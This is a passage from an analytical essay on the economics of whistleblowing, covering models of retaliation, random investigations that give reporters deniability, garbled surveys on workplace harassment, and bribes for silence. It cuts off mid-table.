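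Suppose there are two insiders and 20% of institutions are vindictive, meaning they punish every leaker whatever the cost. The rest are calm and punish only if they gain from it. The second insider leaks if the chance that the institution is vindictive is below 50% and keeps quiet if it is above 50%. In equilibrium, a calm institution punishes the first leaker a quarter of the time. After seeing a punishment, the second insider puts the chance that the institution is vindictive at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 50%, and sometimes keeps quiet. If calm institutions punished more often, the second insider would leak even after seeing a punishment, so punishing would be a waste of money. If they punished less often, a punishment would always keep the second insider quiet, so every calm institution would want to punish. The first leaker therefore faces a 40% chance of punishment, although only 20% of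 institutions are vindictive.

### Reluctance to keep a whistleblower on

The other reason to punish a leaker is that managers may dislike working with someone who reported them. If dismissal gives them satisfaction worth more than k, they will dismiss the person even if no other insider hears of it.

Fear of a second report also makes the threat credible, even without spite. In *The Invisible Hand*, an essay on firms that bully whistleblowers, Sawyer argues that an employee who blows the whistle reveals a greater willingness to take risks, and that the employer worries about a repeat as well as the original issue. If keeping a known whistleblower raises the chance of another leak by 20 percentage points in each later period, then at δ = 0.5 and L = 10, dismissal prevents losses worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 10/0.5 = 2, which equals its cost. The impatient institution now has a reason to carry out a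 threat that was empty when it considered only later insiders.

It is hard for outsiders to tell whether an employer dismissed a worker in retaliation or for poor performance. In a laboratory study by the economists Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, employers could dismiss workers who differed in productivity, so either motive could explain a dismissal. The same ambiguity helps real employers, who can nearly always find some fault with an employee's work.

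### Penalties announced in advance

An institution can also make its threat credible by committing to penalties in advance, as the manager does in the model by Austen-Smith and Feddersen. The model assumes that the manager loses nothing by imposing penalties, so it does not explain why anyone would carry them out. It does explain which disclosures a manager would want to punish.

A violation has a size v between 0 and 1, and only the employee sees it. A manager who hears of it privately can fix it at a cost proportional to its size. An unfixed violation may come out by itself, which is more likely the larger it is, and more likely still if the employee has reported it privately. Exposure costs the firm the repair plus a loss of reputation.

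Suppose a manager cares only about the firm, fixing a violation costs v, and exposure costs 5v. The chance of exposure is 0.25v if the employee stays silent and 0.5v if the manager hears of the violation and does nothing. The manager fixes a reported violation if v is less than 0.5v × 5v, which is true when v is above 0.4. The manager is glad to hear of it only if v is less than 0.25v × 5v, which is true when v is above 0.8.

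| Size of violation | If told, the manager | Penalty for telling the manager | Penalty for going public | What employees do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | does nothing | yes | yes | stay silent or go public |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | fixes it | yes | yes | stay silent or tell the manager |
| Above 0.8 | fixes it | no | no | tell the manager |

In the middle band, the manager punishes the employee and then makes the repair the employee wanted. At v = 0.6, the manager loses 0.45 on average without a report, 0.6 by making the repair, and 0.9 by ignoring a report. Repair is therefore the best response to a report, but the manager would prefer not to have received one.

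For small violations, a fairly light penalty is enough to stop private reports. At v = 0.3, the chance of exposure is 7.5% if the employee stays silent, 15% after a private report that the manager ignores, and 100% if the employee goes public. An ignored private report raises the chance of exposure by only 8% as much as going public does, so a penalty of 8% of the maximum makes it a poor choice. Employees who care little about society then keep quiet, and those who care a lot go public.

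A manager who cares only about society does the reverse and penalises only silence. Under some conditions the two kinds of manager choose different schedules, so an employee who doesn't know the manager's priorities can learn something about them from the announcement. If the policy threatens people who speak up, employees also learn that the manager won't fix minor violations, so they have one less reason to report internally.

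Real institutions can commit to retaliation only in part. A clause that cancels a leaker's share options works automatically, but most retaliation needs a manager to decide on it after the leak, when k is no longer zero.

### Retaliation that a court can't prove

Laws against retaliation raise k. Sawyer argues that firms respond by changing the form of the punishment. Most statutes penalise dismissal, demotion and open discrimination, so the obvious move is to force the whistleblower out in ways that nobody can link to the report. Sawyer describes two methods, delay and disguise, which firms usually combine. The political theorist C. Fred Alford, whom Sawyer quotes, found that US whistleblowers lost their jobs on average about two years after reporting, and that management spent most of that time waiting until it could separate the dismissal from the report.

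A firm may gain more from this than legal safety. Sawyer sees the aftermath of a report as a contest of credibility between the whistleblower and the firm, in which constant criticism wears down the whistleblower and makes the original accusation look weaker. That would make punishment worthwhile for the firm even after the public has heard the accusation.

The reputation condition shows how a law affects an institution that can choose between the two forms. Suppose that δ = 0.9, so that deterring later insiders is worth 9, and that a new law imposes a fine of 20 for retaliation.

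| Form of retaliation | Own cost | Chance of proof | Expected fine | Total cost | Pays if worth 9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open dismissal | 2 | 60% | 12 | 14 | no |
| Covert pressure | 4 | 5% | 1 | 5 | yes |

Before the law, the institution would have fired the leaker openly, at a cost of 2. After it, the institution still retaliates, but covertly, which is slower and less visible and costs 5. Increasing the fine to 50 would raise that cost only to 6.5.

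Sawyer says that covert pressure must be invisible to everyone except its target, but doesn't discuss the fact that pressure nobody else sees can't frighten anyone else. Suppose that colleagues recognize the retaliation only half the time, and otherwise conclude that the institution has let the whistleblower off. The deterrent is then worth 4.5 to the institution, less than the 5 it loses by retaliating, so only an institution that wants to be rid of this particular person would retaliate covertly.

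Colleagues probably recognise retaliation fairly often. Sawyer regards bystanders as essential to bullying, and cites research by the psychologist Vartia in which employees who had witnessed bullying reported more stress than those who had not. Coworkers also know far more than a court does about who used to be in favour and what changed. The firm needs to find treatment that staff can recognise as retaliation but a judge can't, which doesn't seem very difficult.

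Sawyer probably overstates part of the problem by writing that the law protects only against retaliation proved beyond reasonable doubt, which is the standard for criminal trials. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, an employee needs to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer then has to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. A lower standard of proof changes the second row of the table. If the chance of proving covert pressure rose from 5% to 30%, the total cost would rise to 10 and the threat would no longer be credible.

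### Why a politician might ban whistleblowing

Credible retaliation has been harmful in the models so far, but it has a use in Ting's game, because the fear of discipline also makes employees work.

The politician can first choose how far the law protects whistleblowers. The employee then chooses how much effort to put into a project, which determines its quality. Next, the manager decides whether to approve the project and whether to discipline the employee. The employee can reveal the quality to the politician, who can override the manager. The employee and the politician both want only good projects to go ahead, while the manager may lean towards approving or rejecting projects.

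An invented example, much simpler than Ting's game, shows why the answer depends on the manager. The employee sets e, the chance that the project is good, by working harder at a personal cost of 5e². The employee gains 3 if a good project goes ahead and loses 3 if a bad one does. A manager who sees a bad project can impose a further loss of 3 on the employee. The politician gains 10 from a good project and loses 10 from a bad one. One kind of manager approves everything, and the other rejects everything.

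If the manager approves every project and the law bans whistleblowing, the employee's expected payoff is 3e − 3(1 − e) − 3(1 − e) − 5e², which is largest at an effort of e = 0.9. The employee works hard for fear of discipline and because nobody will stop a bad project. If the law protects whistleblowers, the employee can report a bad project, the politician stops it, and the manager can't punish the employee. The expected payoff is then 3e − 5e², which is largest at e = 0.3. The employee works less because they can safely report a project that their own slack work spoiled.

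When the manager rejects everything, even good projects don't go ahead under a ban, so effort is pointless and e is 0. Under protection, the employee can show a good project to the politician, who overrules the manager, so e rises to 0.3.

| Law | Manager approves everything | Manager rejects everything |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on whistleblowing | e = 0.9, politician gets 8 | e = 0, politician gets 0 |
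| Protection | e = 0.3, politician gets 3 | e = 0.3, politician gets 3 |

The politician prefers a ban in the first column and protection in the second, which is Ting's result. If effort stayed at 0.9, whistleblowing would raise the politician's payoff from 8 to 9 by stopping the bad projects. But the fall in effort lowers the payoff by 6, which outweighs that gain. Ting finds that where the manager leans towards rejecting, protection is unambiguously good for the politician, because it also keeps the manager from suppressing effort.

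The case for a ban depends on discipline that makes people work. If the manager in the example couldn't punish anyone, the employee facing a ban would choose e = 0.6, the politician would get 2, and protection would be better even if the manager approved everything.

A legislature also has to write one law for many managers without knowing which way each one leans. In the example, a ban is worth 8 if the manager leans towards approval and 0 otherwise, while protection is worth 3 in both cases, so a ban is better only if more than 37.5% of managers lean towards approval. The argument for a ban is stronger when the manager is known to lean towards approval, as in an agency whose budget depends on approving projects.

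The argument's bigger limit is the kind of wrongdoing it covers. In Ting's game, the employee reports the quality of a project they worked on themselves. A nurse who reports an incompetent surgeon didn't cause the problem by slacking, and protecting the nurse gives them no new reason to slack. The argument applies best to employees who can use a report to cover for their own failures, and these employees also matter for false reports.

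Protection can also backfire in another way, even if every report is true. In the court game by Beim and colleagues, a whistleblower, such as a dissenting judge, bears some burden to signal a lower court's defiance, and the higher court then decides whether the case is worth the time to review. If signalling is easy, the whistleblower signals minor defiance as well as serious defiance, so the higher court learns less from each signal and reviews fewer of the cases it is alerted to. The lower court foresees this and defies the higher court more often. Compliance is highest at an intermediate rate of whistleblowing. Even a whistleblower with the same preferences as the higher court signals too often, because they don't consider that each signal makes the next one less valuable. Some burden on speaking up is therefore useful in this model, although the model gives no reason to think that retaliation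 by the accused is a good way to impose it.

### An experiment on protection and trust

Wallmeier and Promann (2025), in *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, tested in the laboratory whether protecting employees damages their relationship with the manager. In five sessions at the University of Hamburg in June 2016, 147 students played in groups of three as a manager, an employee and a passive third party.

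The manager first chose whether to embezzle. Embezzling earned the manager 50 points and cost the third party 90. The employee could then file a complaint, which always triggered an investigation that cost the manager 10. If the manager had embezzled, the manager also paid a fine of 60 and the third party got 80 back. Each employee decided what to do in both cases, with and without embezzlement, so the researchers could count false complaints as well as true ones.

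The manager and the employee then played a trust game. The manager could send the employee up to 60 points, which the experimenters tripled, and the employee chose how much to return. The manager could instead take up to 30 points from the employee. With immunity, the manager couldn't take points from an employee who had complained. With anonymity, the manager learned of the complaint only after the trust game. Managers kept their role throughout, but the groups changed every period. Each session had eight periods without immunity followed by eight with it, and different students played with and without anonymity.

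| | No protection | Immunity | Anonymity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who would report embezzlement | 72% | 87% | 84% | 89% |
| Employees who would report an innocent manager | 13% | 31% | 22% | 54% |
| Managers who embezzled | 41% | 24% | 32% | 8% |
| Managers who sent the employee money | 30% | 26% | 34% | 17% |

Immunity raised honest reporting and cut embezzlement, and combining it with anonymity almost eliminated embezzlement. Anonymity alone also raised honest reporting and cut embezzlement, but the changes weren't statistically significant. Immunity also led to false reports, since a complaint guaranteed that the manager couldn't take the employee's money.

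The new finding is that adding immunity to anonymity halved the share of managers who trusted the employee, from 34% to 17%. Wallmeier and Promann attribute this to what managers learn when an employee stays silent. A manager who had embezzled without being reported was about 35 percentage points more likely to trust an employee, though this estimate was only weakly significant in the groups without anonymity. With both protections, employees reported every case of embezzlement, so no employee showed loyalty by staying silent.

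This trust rests on the employee's willingness to cover up a crime, so its loss is an odd thing to regret. It was also misplaced, because employees who had kept quiet about embezzlement were no more likely to return a profit to the manager. Employees who had made false complaints were less likely to do so, and managers didn't take either pattern into account.

Still, the lost cooperation can be estimated in the experiment's own points. Each group lost about 14 points a period to embezzlement, investigations and false complaints with no protection, 12 with anonymity and 7 with both protections. Transfers were tripled, so every point a manager sent created two new ones. If the average transfer was about 25, which fits managers who mostly sent 10 or 20 and sometimes 60, the fall in trust from 30% to 17% reduced each group's earnings by about 6.5 points. Groups with both protections therefore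 did about as well as groups with none. Compared with anonymity alone, both protections saved 4 points and lost about 8.5. These totals depend heavily on the experimenters' choice to triple transfers, and only 19 managers played the anonymous versions.

The order of play is another reason for caution. Immunity always came in the second half of a session, so some of its apparent effect may come from managers who had already paid a few fines. Wallmeier and Promann put a break between the halves and controlled for the previous period, but that can't fully separate the effect of immunity from the effect of earlier fines. Their theory also did less well than the table might suggest, since it predicted no embezzlement under anonymity and no difference in cooperation between the two anonymous versions.

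The experiment is less useful as evidence on retaliation, because a manager who took 30 points from an employee gained those points. The threat of punishment was therefore credible without reputation, spite or commitment. Most managers who didn't cooperate took the full 30 whenever the rules allowed it, and they would have gained from taking it even from a stranger who had never complained. A test of the reputation condition would need a punishment that leaves the manager worse off, and later employees who can see whether the manager carried it out.

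Anonymity in the experiment also only delayed the manager's discovery of the complaint. An investigation followed every complaint and never happened without one, so the manager knew from the investigation that the employee had complained. By then the trust game was over and the groups were about to change, whereas a real employee would have had to go back to work for the same manager the next day.

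## How an investigation can reveal its source

Many real investigators expose their sources in the same way as the investigations in Wallmeier and Promann's experiment, because they act only on tips.

In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) consider cases like two police officers on patrol, where only the partner sees what an officer does wrong. They suspect that such small groups explain why stronger guarantees of anonymity did little to increase people's willingness to report in the studies they cite. They propose that the investigator also look into some people whom nobody has accused. An investigation then no longer proves that someone made a report, so the insider has plausible deniability. They use a model, published in 2019, to work out how often the investigator has to do this.

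### The order of moves

The game has three players: an investigator, a boss who may or may not do wrong, and an insider who always knows whether the boss did. The insider has no documents and can offer only their word.

The investigator moves first and announces the probability of investigating after an accusation, σ₁, and after a clean message, σ₀. The boss then decides whether to do wrong and privately tells the insider what punishment will follow an investigation, since a public threat would incriminate the boss. The insider sends an accusation or a clean message, and an investigation follows with the announced probability. The boss sees whether an investigation happens but not the message. Both the investigator and the boss keep their word, perhaps because each has a reputation to protect.

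Chassang and Padró i Miquel use these payoffs as their example:

| Event | Boss | Insider |
|---|---|---|
| Boss does wrong | +5 | 0 |
| Investigation of an honest boss | 0 | −2 |
| Investigation of a guilty boss whom the insider accused | −10 | +4 |
| Investigation of a guilty boss after a clean message | −10 | +1 |
| Each unit of punishment | −20 | −1 |

This insider loses from an investigation of an honest boss, so false accusations don't arise yet.

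### The threat that silences the insider

Suppose that the boss is guilty and threatens a punishment of r if there is an investigation. Let v₁ be the value of an investigation to an insider who has accused the boss, and v₀ its value to one who has sent a clean message. The insider accuses if

σ₁(v₁ − r) ≥ σ₀(v₀ − r).

Solving for r shows that the insider speaks as long as the threat is no larger than (σ₁v₁ − σ₀v₀)/(σ₁ − σ₀). Dividing the top and bottom by σ₀ and writing λ for σ₁/σ₀, the investigation ratio, gives the smallest threat that works:

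r* = (λv₁ − v₀)/(λ − 1) = v₁ + (v₁ − v₀)/(λ − 1).

Since v₁ is larger than v₀, the threat the boss needs falls as λ rises. In the example it is 4 + 3/(λ − 1), which is 7 at λ = 2, 5 at λ = 4 and 4.33 at λ = 10. The boss punishes the insider after any investigation, whatever caused it, so if the two probabilities are close together, the insider is in nearly as much danger after a clean message as after an accusation. Only a very harsh threat then makes the small difference matter.

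Silencing the insider isn't free for the boss. A clean message still leads to an investigation with probability σ₀, and the boss, who can't tell what the insider said, then has to punish someone who obeyed. So the boss expects to lose σ₀(10 + 20r*) by silencing the insider and 10σ₁ by letting the accusation go ahead. Dividing both by σ₀, silencing pays if

10λ > 10 + 20r*.

Substituting r* = (4λ − 1)/(λ − 1) and simplifying gives λ² − 10λ + 3 > 0, which holds once λ is above 5 + √22, or about 9.7. Below that ratio, a guilty boss is better off tolerating the accusation.

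### Acting only on accusations

If insiders always told the truth, the ideal policy would be to investigate every accusation and nothing else. A boss who did wrong would gain 5 and lose 10, so nobody would do wrong, and the investigator would never bother an honest boss.

The same policy fails when the boss uses threats. The boss threatens slightly more than 4, so the insider sends a clean message and no investigation follows. The boss keeps the 5 without having to carry out the threat, and the investigator sees no sign of wrongdoing. The table shows what happens when the investigator still follows up every accusation but also checks some bosses who got a clean message.

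| Clean messages investigated | λ | Threat needed | Boss's payoff from wrongdoing | Boss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | infinite | 4.00 | +5.0 | does wrong, insider silent |
| 1% | 100 | 4.03 | +4.1 | does wrong, insider silent |
| 5% | 20 | 4.16 | +0.3 | does wrong, insider silent |
| 6% | 16.7 | 4.19 | −0.6 | stays honest |
| 10% | 10 | 4.33 | −4.7 | stays honest |

The threat needed barely changes from row to row. The random checks work mainly by making the boss carry out the threat more often, and the boss loses more than 80 each time.

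### The best policy

The investigator wants to deter wrongdoing while investigating as few honest bosses as possible. A boss who lets the accusation go ahead gets 5 − 10σ₁, so σ₁ must be at least 0.5. To stop the boss from silencing the insider instead, λ must be no higher than 9.7, so σ₀ must be at least 0.5/9.7, or about 5.2%. The best policy is to investigate half of all accusations and about 5% of clean reports. Wrongdoing then earns the boss 0, the same as honesty, and Chassang and Padró i Miquel assume an indifferent boss stays honest. Nobody does wrong, accuses or punishes, so the only investigations are the checks on honest bosses.

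Chassang and Padró i Miquel worry that a government that ignored half of all accusations would seem to be protecting the corrupt. They suggest that it could restrict itself to policies that follow up every accusation. In their example, with σ₁ = 1, the investigator has to check 5.4% of clean reports instead of 5.2%, which is only about two extra investigations for every thousand honest bosses.

The boss has little doubt here about what the insider said, although the term "deniability" suggests otherwise. A boss who thought an accusation and a clean message equally likely would, after an investigation at λ = 9.7, put the chance of an accusation at 9.7/10.7, or 91%. The insider is protected by the expense of punishing after every investigation, including those the insider did not cause.

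The policy is therefore sensitive to how much the boss dislikes punishing people. If each unit of punishment reduced the boss's payoff by 2 instead of 20, silencing would be worthwhile at any ratio above about 2.3, and the investigator would have to check 22% of clean reports. Random checks would hardly make the threat more burdensome for a boss who enjoys revenge.

### Threats and bribes

A boss could also buy silence by promising a bribe that is paid if no investigation happens. The bribe has to be r* to have the same effect as a threat of r*. When either one works, there is usually no investigation, so the boss usually has to pay the bribe but seldom has to carry out the threat.

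Suppose the investigator follows up every accusation and 1% of clean messages, so that r* is 4.03. Suppose also that each unit of bribe costs the boss 1 and each unit of punishment costs 20. The bribe costs 3.99 on average, because the boss pays it 99% of the time. The threat costs 0.81 on average, because the boss carries it out only 1% of the time.

Random checks erode this advantage. With these costs, bribes become cheaper than threats once the investigator checks more than 1 in 21 clean reports (4.8%), which is just below the rate in the best policy. Under that policy, a boss who could bribe would earn about 0.4 from wrongdoing, and the investigator would have to check about 8% of clean reports to prevent the wrongdoing. Chassang and Padró i Miquel assume that the boss uses only threats, and they give conditions under which a boss who could also bribe would still choose threats. Those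 conditions are plausible for a police officer whose partner depends on them for backup, but less so for a contractor with plenty of cash.

### What complaint rates show about hidden wrongdoing

An investigator who receives no complaints can't tell honesty from intimidation. The same boss and insider produce both kinds of silence under different policies:

| Accusations investigated | Clean reports investigated | λ | Boss | Complaint |
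|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 30 | does wrong and silences the insider | no |
| 30% | 5% | 6 | does wrong | yes |
| 60% | 10% | 6 | stays honest | no |

Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove a general version of this. If the investigator doesn't know the payoffs of the people involved, any complaint rate under a single policy is compatible with any amount of wrongdoing, from none to universal, because people may stay silent when they have nothing to report or when they are afraid, and complaints may be true or malicious.

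Comparing two policies gives information if the investigator scales both probabilities by the same factor, which leaves λ unchanged. The threat that silences an insider depends only on λ, as does the boss's choice between silencing the insider and allowing the accusation, so the message can change only if the boss's conduct changes. Raising the rates of investigation can make a guilty boss honest but never an honest boss guilty, so any change in a message means that the boss has stopped doing wrong.

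Suppose 30 of every 100 offices produce complaints when the investigator follows up 15% of accusations and 3% of clean reports. The investigator doubles both rates, and the number of offices with complaints falls to 12. At least 18 of the 100 offices must have stopped doing wrong. The true number may be higher, because some offices that produced no complaints before or after may also have stopped. The size of the change gives the same lower bound if complaints rise, which can happen when a reformed boss no longer silences a malicious insider.

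The investigator can therefore first lower λ until people are willing to complain, then raise both rates together until complaints drop off.

All of this assumes that bosses have had time to adjust. If only insiders have reacted, scaling both rates changes no messages, but raising one rate can still be informative. If the investigator raises only the rate for clean reports, and no insider is malicious, the increase in complaints is a lower bound on the wrongdoing that insiders had been hiding. If the investigator raises only the rate for accusations, and the boss learns about the message only from whether there is an investigation, the increase in complaints is a lower bound on the number of malicious insiders.

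### Malicious insiders and honest bosses

Deniability also protects liars. In one of the paper's variations on the example, an investigation lowers an honest boss's payoff by 2 and a guilty one's by 10. The insider gains 2 when the investigated boss is honest, 3.5 when the boss is guilty and the insider accused them, and 1 when the boss is guilty and the insider didn't. Suppose the investigator follows up 30% of accusations and 2% of clean reports, so λ = 15, and that there is a second boss with nothing to gain from wrongdoing.

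The boss who can gain 5 does wrong and silences the insider, which is worthwhile for a guilty boss when the ratio is above about 8.7. The boss with nothing to gain stays honest. A threat of 2 would silence this boss's insider too, but an investigation does an honest boss so little harm that the threat is worthwhile only above a ratio of 21. The honest boss therefore accepts the accusation, and the investigator receives complaints only about honest bosses.

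Random checks can also make honesty less attractive. In another variation, an honest boss loses 4.5 if investigated. If the investigator follows up 60% of accusations and 10% of clean reports, an honest boss expects −0.45 and a guilty one 5 − 6 = −1, so the boss stays honest. If the investigator follows up 40% of clean reports instead, the honest boss expects −1.8. The guilty boss still expects −1, because the insider accuses them and the 60% rate still applies, so wrongdoing becomes the better choice. Tax inspections and accounting reviews probably do an innocent person limited damage, but an investigation for sexual misconduct can ruin them, so the argument for random checks is weaker there.

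Scaling both rates still works despite these complications, because the proof allows for malicious insiders and for harm to honest people. A fall in complaints after any other policy change may be misleading. Chassang and Padró i Miquel construct a case in which the share of offices with complaints falls from 70% to 30% while the share with wrongdoing rises from zero to 30%.

### Keeping the promise to investigate at random

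The investigator also has to keep a promise to make random checks, even though they look wasteful. Under the best policy no boss does wrong, so every random check finds an honest boss, and an investigator with a tight budget will want to drop the checks. Once bosses expect the random checks to stop, they can again conclude from an investigation that someone has accused them.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest building the randomness into the way insiders report. Each insider privately picks one of two lotteries. The one for accusing comes up "investigate" with probability σ₁, and the other does so with probability σ₀. The investigator sees only the result and always obeys it, so nobody has to decide to ignore an accusation, and the insider can see how the protection works. The investigator can still calculate the share of insiders who chose to accuse. If the probabilities are 50% and 5%,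 and 14% of the lotteries come up "investigate", that share is (0.14 − 0.05)/(0.50 − 0.05), or 20%.

An investigator can also hide a tip without randomizing, by having another plausible reason to act. Cheng, Kim and Tam (2026), in *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability*, study someone who receives a hidden message and may act on it only in ways that their public information could also justify. One application is a compliance officer who hears from a whistleblower. They find that when the public information points in one direction, the message can strengthen or soften the officer's response but can't justify a response in the opposite direction. For example, if a firm's expense records already look suspicious, the officer can act on a tip by ordering a full audit instead of sending a letter, but if the records look clean, an audit would expose the tip. The approach therefore fails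 when nothing else looks wrong, which is when whistleblowers are most useful.

### A stricter standard of deniability

For Chassang and Padró i Miquel, the insider has enough deniability when retaliation is no longer worthwhile. Richter and Kusner require that the accused organisation learn almost nothing about whether anyone reported it. In their setting, an auditor repeatedly chooses which of several organisations to audit, and adding or removing a single report may change the probability of any pattern of audits by at most δ. Any test the organisation applies to those patterns then has a detection rate at most δ above its false-alarm rate.

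For the boss and the insider, this standard means that σ₁ − σ₀ can't exceed δ. With δ = 0.1, the investigator must check 40% of clean reports instead of 5%, because deterring wrongdoing still requires following up half of all accusations. The extra checks protect the insider from a boss who would retaliate whatever the consequences.

Richter and Kusner also prove that the obvious way of randomising does badly by their standard. Suppose the auditor sometimes chooses an organisation at random and otherwise chooses the one with the most reports. To meet the standard with ten organisations and δ = 0.1, the auditor has to choose at random at least 89% of the time. It therefore audits the most-reported organisation at most 20% of the time, compared with 10% if it always chose at random. These limits hold even if that organisation has a hundred reports and the others have none.

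Their alternative is to add random noise to each organisation's count and audit the one with the highest total. For a single choice between two organisations at δ = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about four reports. The auditor picks the organisation with more reports 96% of the time if it leads by ten, but only 57% of the time if it leads by one. Noisy counts therefore suit large organisations with many witnesses. They help little when a police officer's partner is the only witness, because a single report can't have much influence on an audit and also stay hidden.

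The guarantee covers one report at a time, so an insider who files five reports has a fifth of the protection. It also depends on the auditor not leaking, and Richter and Kusner tested it only in simulations.

### Random checks in practice

Chassang and Padró i Miquel offer one real case, which they describe as an anecdote. Until 2004, the UK's Financial Reporting Review Panel, which examined the accounts of listed companies, acted only on complaints, so a company under investigation could guess who had reported it. The person best placed to complain about a company's accounts is often its own auditor, who risks losing the client. The panel then began to investigate companies on its own initiative, between 180 and 270 a year by Chassang and Padró i Miquel's figures. Complaints rose from an average of 4 a year in 1999–2004 to 50 a year in 2005–2011.

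Other things changed at the same time, including accounting standards across Europe. The new policy may also have encouraged complaints in more than one way. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Muço, 2019) suggests that random audits might encourage whistleblowing because they provide deniability and make it more likely that somebody will listen. An auditor who saw the panel become active may have concluded that complaining had become worthwhile.

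The threat of retaliation can also make reports uninformative when there is no investigator. An earlier draft of *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) cites a study that found 99.1% of feedback on eBay was positive. The draft attributes this to the threat of retaliation and warns that government schemes that survey citizens about corrupt officials may have the same problem.

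### Deliberately noisy surveys

Most of the experimental evidence comes from surveys, which raise the same problem in a simpler form. Employees who report a manager's misconduct in a survey fear that their answers will leak. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response. The respondent secretly rolls a die and, for example, says "yes" on a 1 or 2 and tells the truth otherwise, so a "yes" may come from the die.

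The weakness of randomised response is that respondents control their answers. A frightened person whose die roll calls for "yes" can say "no" instead. As more people do this, the remaining "yes" answers become more incriminating, which frightens more people. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) shows that in theory randomised response is no better than asking directly. It proposes hard garbling, in which the survey system itself changes some "no" answers to "yes", and this outperformed direct questions in the paper's laboratory experiments. An earlier version (Chassang and Zehnder, 2019) reports that players at first departed from the theory's predictions but converged on them when they could learn from other players' data. A technique that works in a single survey may therefore stop working when the survey is repeated every year.

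Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested hard garbling at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. They surveyed 2,245 workers from two of its factories by phone, outside working hours, and asked whether their supervisor had threatened them or harassed them physically or sexually in the past year. Interviewers questioned some workers in the ordinary way. For the others, the system kept every "yes" but changed 20% of "no" answers to "yes", as the interviewer explained beforehand.

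| Reported in the past year | Direct questions | Increase with hard garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points |

These are increases in the answers workers meant to give. The researchers removed the noise by subtracting 0.2 from the recorded share of "yes" answers and dividing by 0.8. For physical harassment, a recorded share of 24.6% gives an estimate that 5.7% of workers meant to answer "yes". A leaked "yes" to that question would be genuine only 23% of the time.

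The noise makes small rates hard to estimate, so Boudreau and colleagues fixed the garbling in advance at two in every ten consecutive workers. For a survey of 1,000 people with a true rate of 5.7%, independent random changes would add an error of about 1.5 percentage points, and fixing the number reduces that to about 0.4. The manufacturer could therefore learn that the problem was widespread. An estimated 72% of teams had at least one worker whom a supervisor had threatened, and an estimated 40% had at least one whom a supervisor had sexually harassed. But the manufacturer couldn't use a single recorded "yes" to discipline a supervisor, because most recorded yeses were noise.

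The experiment supports the theory's prediction that insiders speak more freely when a record doesn't prove they spoke. It doesn't test what the theory predicts about bosses, because no investigation followed an individual answer and supervisors had no chance to respond to the new method with threats. The experiment also depended on respondents trusting the interviewers, who heard their real answers. One interviewer didn't follow the procedure for entering answers, so the researchers discarded that person's 101 interviews.

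It is also not certain that workers responded to the garbling itself. The interviewers told workers in the garbling group that the system made it safe to report a problem, and some may have believed that without following the rest. Boudreau and colleagues have since found similar increases in a community survey and a pilot. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial that would survey 5,377 workers, compare garbling rates of 20% and 1%, and make the assurances as similar as possible across groups. The survey would also ask about fatal accidents at the factory, which newspapers would have covered, to see whether garbling leads people to report things that never happened. The registry entry of the same title (Boudreau, 2026) still listed the trial as in development in January, with an end date of 31 March 2026.

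If workers reason as the theory supposes, the two garbling rates should lead to very different levels of reporting. At 20%, a recorded "yes" is five times as likely when the worker's real answer was "yes" as when it was "no". At 1%, it is a hundred times as likely, and a leaked "yes" about physical harassment would be genuine about 86% of the time. If workers report as much at 1% as at 20%, they may not understand the probabilities. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that workers may instead expect anyone who sees a leaked record to know that the survey used garbling but not how much.

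## How institutions keep information from coming out

Random checks and garbled surveys make it safer to speak, but an institution can also keep a secret without frightening anyone. It can pay insiders to stay silent, pay outlets not to publish, use the state's power to block the story, or tell so few people that hardly anyone has anything to leak.

### Paying the insider

In Ercole's condition for speaking, silence is worth 0. If the institution pays S for silence, the break-even probability rises to

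(P + c + S) / (B + P).

Suppose an insider gains B = 100 if a report succeeds, loses P = 90 if it fails, and bears a cost of c = 10 either way. Without a payment for silence, the insider gains from reporting only if the chance of success is above 53%. A payment of 30 raises that threshold to 68%. A payment of 90 raises it to 100%, so even an insider who is sure of success gains nothing by speaking. The payment affects the decision in the same way as an equal increase in the cost of reporting, but it benefits an insider who stays silent.

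Protecting insiders from punishment makes their silence more expensive to buy. An insider with a 60% chance of success expects to gain 14 by speaking when the punishment P is 90, 34 when it is 40, and 50 when there is none. To keep the insider quiet, the institution has to match that gain. Wealthy wrongdoers can often afford it. Harvey Weinstein had paid off at least eight women before newspapers first reported the allegations against him in 2017, according to the account that Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues cite.

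*Whistle-Blowing and Incentives in Firms* (Friebel and Guriev, 2012) examines how such payments affect the rest of the firm. An earlier version, *Earnings Manipulation and Incentives in Firms* (2004), sets out the model in full. A chief executive runs a firm with two divisions, each of which produces 1 if its manager succeeds and 0 otherwise. Each manager sees only their own result. The chief executive sees both and can add one unit to the total reported to investors, which raises the share price until the truth comes out.

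Suppose both divisions fail and the chief executive reports 1. Neither manager can prove this is false, because the other division might have succeeded. But if one division succeeds and the chief executive reports 2, the manager of the failed division knows the report is a lie, since a total of 2 requires both to succeed. The bribe therefore goes to the manager who did badly, because that manager has the evidence.

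The two of them bargain over what silence is worth. Let s be the fraction of the firm's shares that the chief executive can sell early, l the fraction the chief executive must hold until the truth is known, and γ the manager's share of the gain from a deal. Silence raises the value of the early shares by s. The firm pays the bribe b, so the chief executive bears only the fraction s + l of it, and the other shareholders bear the rest. The joint gain is s + (1 − s − l)b, the manager gets γ of that, and solving for b gives

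b = γs / (1 − γ(1 − s − l)).

A manager who expects a bribe after failing has less reason to succeed. If the bonus for success is w, the bribe is b, and effort e costs e²/2, the manager's best effort is w − eb, because a manager who fails receives b whenever the other division succeeds.

Friebel and Guriev work an example with γ = 0.5, in which inflating the results eventually costs the firm 0.3.

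| | Honest reports | Inflated reports |
|---|---|---|
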